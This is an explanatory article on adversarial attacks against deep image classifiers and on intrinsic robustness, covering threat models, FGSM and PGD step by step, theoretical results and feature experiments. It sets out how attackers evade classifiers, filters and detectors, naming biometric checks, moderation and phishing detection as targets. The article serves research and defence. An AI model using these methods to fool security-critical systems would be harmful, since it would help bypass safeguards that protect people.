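# Intrinsic adversarial robustness of deep vision systems in security-critical use

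## What an adversarial attack on a vision system is

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate change to its input that makes the system give a wrong answer, although a person would still judge the altered input correctly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Shifting the pixels of a photograph by a few levels of brightness, too little for most people to notice, can make an ordinary image classifier misclassify nearly every picture it would otherwise get right. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. It is intrinsic when it comes from the model's own features, weights or architecture rather than from a filter or detector that engineers add around the model.

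### Images, classifiers and gradients

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. A photograph from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, has about 150,000 numbers at the input size most networks use. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. The whole list is a vector, written x.

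A classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In a deep network, the function is a long chain of simple operations whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, the weights θ. Training adjusts these weights using a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x with correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights measures how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training images.

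The calculation used in training to find how the model's error changes with each weight can also find how it changes with each pixel. An attacker can therefore keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the error.

### The discovery in 2013

Researchers were studying ways to evade spam filters by 2004, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), but that work concerned linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. In 2013, two groups independently showed that gradients make it easy to evade more complicated models.

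One group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues mainly attacked detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector's internals could do nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled with the detector's own verdicts. In a secondary demonstration on images, the attack made a classifier take a handwritten 3 for a 7, and the permitted change was large enough to see. In a result from the PDF experiment that is still relevant, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because their gradients were close to zero and the attack stalled. Adding a term to the attacker's objective that pulled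 the file towards known legitimate files let the attack proceed.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the imperceptible version in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change r, by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign x + r to a class they chose. They tested this on AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, using randomly selected pictures, and it classified every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness levels out of 256.

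The examples also transferred from one network to another, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained small networks on each half. They then took adversarial digits made for one network and enlarged the distortion to a standard deviation of 0.1. These digits fooled a differently built network trained on the same half 98% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

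### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a vision system is robust means little unless it comes with a threat model, a statement of what the system is robust against. Biggio and colleagues define the threat model by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For example, a person on a watchlist only needs the system not to recognise them, while an impostor needs it to match them to a specific person.

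Capability usually takes the form of a perturbation budget ε, the largest change δ that the attacker may add to the image. Two measures of size dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robust image classifiers, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An attacker may therefore change every colour value by up to eight levels in CIFAR-10 and up to four in ImageNet. The ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows an attacker to change one colour value by half its range or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. Researchers choose these limits so that no permitted change should alter the image's true label. Without such a limit the test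 would be meaningless, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget above 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

A white-box attacker knows the model's code and weights. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed around the particular defence in place. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the scores or labels that come back. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to create adversarial images, and submits those images to the real target. Although white-box access is often unrealistic, evaluators assume it because they want to know the worst case and because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out.

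### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every such change, and computing the exact figure is intractable for networks of useful size. An attack that finds a change that causes a misclassification proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists. Attacks can therefore only give an upper bound on robust accuracy.

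Certified robust accuracy approaches from below. It counts the images that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate, a mathematical guarantee computed for that image, rules out any change of answer within the budget. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate by itself establishes only that the answer is stable; a model can be stably wrong, which is why the measure requires correctness as well. The quantities always stand in this order:

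certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its accuracy fell to 73.71%, with about one image in five going from right to wrong, under attacks that could change each color value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Two standard attacks, step by step

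The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ the loss becomes roughly

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each pixel value contributes separately, so the best choice is to move it by the full ε, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

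x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, because thousands of individually negligible changes all push it in the same direction. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. On CIFAR-10, with ε set to 0.1 on that experiment's rescaled pixels, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87%, and the network's average confidence in the wrong labels was 97%.

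FGSM trusts the straight-line approximation across the whole budget. Where the loss surface bends, one big step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each one. The version that became standard is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
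2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted band back to the edge of the band. This is the projection, Π.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, and restart from another random point if computing time allows.

Steps 2 to 4 together make the update

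xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original value is 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the slope is positive for three steps of 2, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 106. FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 108 and left it there.

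A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network by adversarial training, which means training on freshly attacked images. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. When the seven-step attack images were generated using an ordinarily trained copy, the hardened network's accuracy was 86.0%, so a tester who used only that transfer attack would have thought the hardened network nearly immune.

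To test whether PGD is strong enough to stand in for "every change", Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD is strong enough for the networks they tried. As they acknowledged, it does not rule out a rare, much worse point that gradients fail to reach. It also does not show that PGD is strong enough against a defence that spoils the gradients themselves.

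### Why random noise is a poor test

Fog, blur, sensor noise and compression also degrade images, and engineers have long tested for them. A model can handle these corruptions tolerably well yet have no resistance to attack. In the benchmark of Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on clean images, 73.46% averaged over common corruptions, and 0.0% under attack. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the figures are 76.52%, 38.12% and 0.0%.

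The difference follows from the formula for FGSM. Random noise changes some pixels in the direction that raises the loss and others in the direction that lowers it, so their effects mostly cancel. If all the slopes were equal in size, a sign attack on a CIFAR-10 image would change the loss about 55 times as much as random noise of the same amplitude typically does (roughly the square root of 3,072, the number of pixel values in the image). Training on random noise also barely helps against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues added noise of the full attack budget to every pixel of their training digits, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise.

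### What makes a use security-critical

A use of computer vision is security-critical when someone gains from a particular error and can keep trying until it happens. Average error rates are misleading in these cases because the attacker chooses the inputs. Even if each independent attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

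Biometric checks fit this description. NIST reports that ID.me, which verifies faces for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, mostly by people seeking unemployment benefits. They used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) adds autonomous driving and content moderation to the sensitive uses. In moderation, the attacker controls every pixel of the uploaded file and can try again from a new account, so the digital threat model fits almost exactly. A saboteur who targets a car's cameras has to alter the road sign or other object itself, but can rehearse on a car of the same model. In baggage screening, the smuggler controls how items are arranged in the bag. Repeated attempts are risky because a failed one may end in arrest, though testing with harmless bags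 would carry little risk.

Real attackers also use simple methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients. A secure system therefore needs much more than resistance to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes, a point Croce and colleagues make about their own benchmark.

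### Robustness inside the model and around it

Designers can protect a vision system by changing the model or by leaving it unchanged and adding a defense in front of it. One such defense is purification, which cleans the image, often with a generative model, before the classifier receives it. Another is a detector, which is meant to reject suspicious inputs.

Adding a filter or detector appeals to people who cannot retrain their model. But a white-box attacker can treat a filter c followed by a classifier f as a single function, f(c(x)), and search for inputs that it gets wrong. Many filters make gradients useless for this search without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. Detectors are vulnerable too. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them, and according to NIST, later work found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.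 Brau and colleagues report that filters and detectors usually hold against known attacks until someone uses a stronger or better-tuned one.

Changing the model itself does not guarantee robustness. On the 2021 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, four published CIFAR-10 defences from 2019 and 2020 kept between 0.26% and 7.15% accuracy under attack. But intrinsic robustness is a property of the model, so it remains when an attacker gets past all the protections around it.

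### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether a vision model will hold up is of several kinds, and they answer different questions:

- Mathematical theory: are adversarial examples unavoidable, and under what assumptions?
- Experiments on features: which learned patterns does an attack exploit?
- Comparisons with human and animal vision: do brains share the weakness, and can models borrow what protects them?
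- Standard attack tests: how do models rank against the same strong attacks?
- Attempts to break one defence: does it survive an attacker who has studied it?
- Proofs: for which images can no change within the budget alter the answer?
- Trials on physical objects and products: does an attack survive printing, distance, lighting and the rest of the system?
- The assurance file before deployment: does all this justify relying on the system for a particular job?

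## What mathematical theory says about the vulnerability

Theorists have asked whether better training could remove adversarial examples or whether they are inherent to high-dimensional data. They have proved many results, mostly about data much simpler than photographs. A theorem applies to a real vision system only to the extent that natural images match its assumptions.

### Many small changes add up

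The oldest argument concerns a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, the weighted sum of its inputs w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. The weights are the slopes of this score, so FGSM makes the worst possible change within a budget ε, moving the score by ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by only ε √(Σᵢ wᵢ²).

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and the budget is 4/255, the score moves by:

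- (4/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 2.4 under the worst change
- (4/255) × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.006 under typical random noise

The ratio is √d for an input of d values, which is about 388 here and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that any linear model with enough inputs can have adversarial examples, and that deep networks have them because their parts behave almost linearly.

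In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument that images are vulnerable because small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a classifier's score. They objected that the unaltered image's score also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to use only the right half, so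 an attacker could change its answer only by altering that half enough to change a person's answer as well.

The worked example has the same gap. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the pattern in the photograph, the terms in the clean score largely cancel, typically leaving a score around 0.2, and changing every value by a third of one brightness level is enough to flip it. If the weights line up with the pattern, the clean score can run into the tens, and a change of 2.4 hardly matters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore requires the clean score to be small compared with the total size of the weights.

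Tanay and Griffin's own explanation was that a class boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy, because few images lie where it would cause mistakes, but it brings the boundary close to all the images. This fits the 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, which describes a deep network's boundary as far from a typical image in most random directions and very near in a few.

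Deep networks are not linear, and measurements count against the simplest version of the linearity argument. Many networks are made of linear pieces that meet at boundaries. According to *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. But adversarial examples don't require perfect linearity. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a small step along the gradient flips the answer of a fully connected network with random weights, with probability approaching one as the number of inputs grows. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks with random weights and cites other groups' proofs for trained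 two-layer networks. Trained vision systems have far more than two layers, and their weights are not random.

### When accuracy depends on fragile features

The linear argument does not explain why training would leave a classifier dependent on thousands of tiny contributions. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, offered a reason: those contributions may be what makes it accurate. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of feature:

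- One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only about 51% of the time. The average of these features has the same mean as each one but a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign predicts the label correctly about 99.9% of the time.

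An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Averaging the weak features then gives the right label about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature, which is +1 or −1, barely changes, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack. The weak features are non-robust because they predict the label on ordinary data, but a change within the budget can reverse them.

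Tsipras and colleagues proved that against this attacker, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ obeys

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · δ

For p = 0.95 the right-hand side is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The bound holds because the classifier cannot tell attacked inputs from certain clean ones. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four in five of these right, which it can do only by following the weak features. An attacker can take an input whose strong feature is right and reverse the weak ones. The result is statistically identical to a clean input from the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier gives it the opposite label at least four times in five. Under attack, the classifier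 therefore correctly labels at most a fifth of the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, which is 19% of all inputs.

More data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution, but the training method matters. Tsipras and colleagues showed that in this model, training a standard linear classifier in the ordinary way gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, whereas minimising the loss under attack gives p for both.

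### Whether image classes are far enough apart

The theorem applies only if classes overlap once the attacker has moved the inputs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance, on the 0-to-1 scale, between images with different labels in four collections, including MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from some of the ImageNet classes).

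| Collection | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual budget ε | Smaller distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

A handful of duplicates and very noisy images were excluded from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the attacker's perturbation budget, so an attacker cannot make two such images identical, even by altering both within that budget.

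Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that no change smaller than r can fool. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the right class remains the nearest. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

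The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks because ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel value, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a good deal somewhere. A large minimum distance mainly indicates that the collection has few near-duplicates with conflicting labels. Constructing the ideal classifier also requires every possible image of each class, not just a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish what the full distributions look like, and that their proof does not show how to train such a classifier.

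Human vision is better support for their position, since people recognise objects accurately despite small changes to pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that a model trained for accuracy may rely on such patterns even where a robust and accurate alternative exists. That reply is compatible with the separation theorem, because a trade-off can be avoidable in principle and still appear in nearly every trained model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on clean images, depending on the benchmark, than ordinary models of the same or similar design.

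### Learning a robust classifier can take more data

The existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that one can be learned from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows this with a "No Free Robustness" theorem. In its family of problems, a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple method always learns a perfectly accurate one, but there is still no guarantee that a robust one can be learned.

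Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much more data robust generalization can require than ordinary generalization. Their two classes are round clouds of normally distributed points centred on θ and −θ, in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ has a size of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of about d^¼, up to a constant, so any one coordinate is mostly noise.

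A single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier uses the example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. When it scores a new point, the signal in the d coordinates adds up to about d, while the noise largely cancels.

The attacker benefits from the noise in the weights. Because the weights have a typical size of σ, a change of ε in every coordinate can move the score by about εdσ, which easily exceeds the signal of d. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The signal then wins once n is larger than roughly ε²σ², which is

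n ≈ ε²√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm's robust accuracy is on average barely above one half at best. For a fixed perturbation budget ε, moving from CIFAR-10 images to photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would require about seven times as many examples.

More data removes the vulnerability in the model of Schmidt and colleagues but does not help in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The difference arises because the clouds of data points in the Schmidt model are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

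The distribution of the data matters as much as its dimension. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change a value's sign. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to an ordinary network gave nearly the best robustness then known on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. A defence tested only on MNIST may therefore work because the images are almost black and white.

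The √d formula does not carry over to natural photographs, which do not form round clusters and are not limited to black and white pixels. Experiments give more support to the qualitative prediction that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that resisted attack on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images, although its clean test accuracy was about 87%. Yang and colleagues later found a similar gap of 50 points between robust accuracy on training and test images. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. These results are consistent with a shortage of data, though a poor training method could produce the same pattern.

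### High-dimensional geometry

Another group of theorems starts from the fact that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any chosen equator. If the sphere has radius 1 and n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface therefore begins only 2.33/√n above the equator, or about 0.10 in 500 dimensions, and most points on the sphere are a short distance from it.

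Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to a classifier's mistakes. By an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least around them, a cap is the arrangement of errors that keeps them farthest from the average point. If a model classifies a fraction p of the sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most of order

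Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. The bound holds for every model, whatever its design.

"Adversarial Spheres" studied an artificial task in 500 dimensions, in which networks had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Across 60 trained networks, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. So in this task, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. A network whose design suited the task reached a perfect solution with unlimited data and had no adversarial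 examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to the cube of all images with values from 0 to 1. Write U for the highest density of a class, relative to images spread evenly over the cube. If the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

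1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For evenly spread images, U is 1, and the probability is 99.97% when ε = 1. A step of that size is very small compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is about 55.

But images spread evenly over the cube are static, and natural images occupy a tiny part of it. Suppose, generously, that a class fills half the range in each of the 3,072 directions. U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, far above the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The theorem is weaker still for ℓ∞ changes. At 8/255, its lower bound on the probability is negative even for static. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets nearly match the ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much in general.

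Shafahi and colleagues also showed that higher dimension alone does not make images more vulnerable. If every pixel of a digit becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the Euclidean distance within which adversarial examples are unavoidable grows by a factor of b, exactly as the image's Euclidean norm does. CIFAR-10 images were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to almost the same number of values, which they attribute to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

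Gilmer and colleagues found direct evidence that networks could be more robust on real images than they are. They constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST images, and the average distance from an image to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. Geometry alone would therefore allow a network with about the same error rate to be some five times as robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly judges that concentration of this kind is probably not enough to explain practical adversarial examples, because real data may lie near structured, lower-dimensional surfaces.

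*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) avoids the problem of unknown image distributions by adding normally distributed noise to an image and applying the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions to the noisy copies. If a network misclassifies 1% of copies with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each value, then at least half of the copies lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.23 of a misclassified input. By comparison, the noise itself has a length of about 39 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The assumption of a normal distribution holds for any photograph because the noise is chosen to be normal, but the conclusion applies to the noisy copies and not to the clean original.

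### Fitting data smoothly takes many parameters

A robust network has to change its output slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which it can amplify a change in its input, so a low constant means a smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness requires size. A model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise allows must have, up to logarithmic factors and terms for the noise and the closeness of the fit,

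Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd / p)

A model needs about n parameters to fit n examples of dimension d, but at that size its Lipschitz constant is at least about √d. Keeping the constant at a fixed low value takes d times as many parameters, or about n·d.

The proof uses a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them can be expected to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

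The law has three assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that smooth functions of them really are nearly constant. This holds for normal distributions, spheres, some curved surfaces and mixtures of these.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits part of that noise. A model whose training stops earlier escapes the law.
- The weights are of moderate size.

Ordinary training keeps weights moderate, and large networks often fit their training labels perfectly. Isoperimetry is the doubtful assumption, because nobody has a mathematical description of natural photographs to check it against. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops it and allows any bounded data, but the resulting bound is only √(n/p). This bound permits a smooth fit with n parameters, so it does not show that d times as many are needed.

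Theorists have since closed some of the other gaps. The original law concerns numerical outputs, but a classifier's scores can be multiplied by any positive constant without changing its answers, so their Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the average distance from an image to the class boundary. They proved that a classifier which fits noisy data and keeps this distance large again needs about n·d parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable. Their proof still assumes isoperimetry, and the average distance can be large even when many images lie close to the boundary. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites another extension of the law, in which Das and colleagues cover a family of training losses that includes common ones for classification.

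The limit on the weights is unnecessary for the shallowest networks. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved, up to a logarithmic factor, a conjecture from the work that preceded Bubeck and Sellke, for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear neurons. Each neuron puts a crease in the function along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel each other, so a smooth function can have only gentle creases, however large the weights are. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks can break the law if their weights are unlimited. Shmalo's proof again assumes that the data are uniform on a sphere or normally distributed.

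All these laws set a minimum size but do not guarantee that a larger network will be robust. Bubeck and Sellke tried to estimate the minimum for real images in a passage they call highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension, the number of directions in which images actually vary. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives a minimum of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust networks appeared at between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶ parameters.

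Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, assuming that the effective dimension of the data is about a hundredth of the number of values in each image. The largest robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. But they also cite a study that puts the effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the estimate to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size that such networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke caution that the relevant dimension may be larger than such studies find, because images packed into a small region behave in their formula as if they had more dimensions.

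## Experiments on the features that networks learn

Tsipras and colleagues modeled how a classifier could get its accuracy from fragile features, but the features in their model are random numbers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether photographs also contain such features.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A measure of how furry a picture looks would be one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

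- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that the feature tends to agree with the label.
- f is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ for each image.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor an animal's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

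### Training images filtered through a robust network

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used a network as the filter instead:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For a training image x, record the activations in the layer just before the class scores.
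3. Take another training image at random and adjust its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Give the resulting picture the label of x.

The starting picture is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it cannot help predict the label. The features that do predict it should be roughly those that the robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these pictures without any attacks and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they made another set of pictures using an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

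| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered through the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered through the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

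Changing only the training pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps hardly lowered the figure, and other architectures gave the same results, so it is unlikely that the pictures merely encode the first network's weights. At the standard budget of 0.5, however, the new network has less than a third of the robust accuracy of the network used as the filter. Some of the loss comes from the artificial look of the pictures. A network trained on a similar set of pictures, generated starting from noise, had 62% robust accuracy on unseen pictures that had gone through the same filter and 48% on real ones.

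### Learning from wrong labels

The better-known experiment keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training photograph and used PGD to find a change of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network assign the photograph to that class. They then relabelled the altered photograph with the target class. To a person, the photographs look normal but have the wrong labels. In the random-label set, the target was random for each photograph. In the shifted-label set, the target was the next class on the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and deer were labelled "dogs".

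New networks trained on these sets did surprisingly well on clean, correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, networks trained on the random-label set reached 63.3% and those trained on the shifted-label set reached 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

In the shifted-label set, the attack added the invisible patterns typical of deer to pictures of cats, and those pictures were labeled "deer". Pictures that visibly showed deer were labeled "dog". A clean photograph of a deer contains both the patterns and the shape, so for a network trained on this set, the patterns indicate "deer" and the shape indicates "dog". The new network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class on the list for 16.2%, so it relied more on the patterns than on the shapes.

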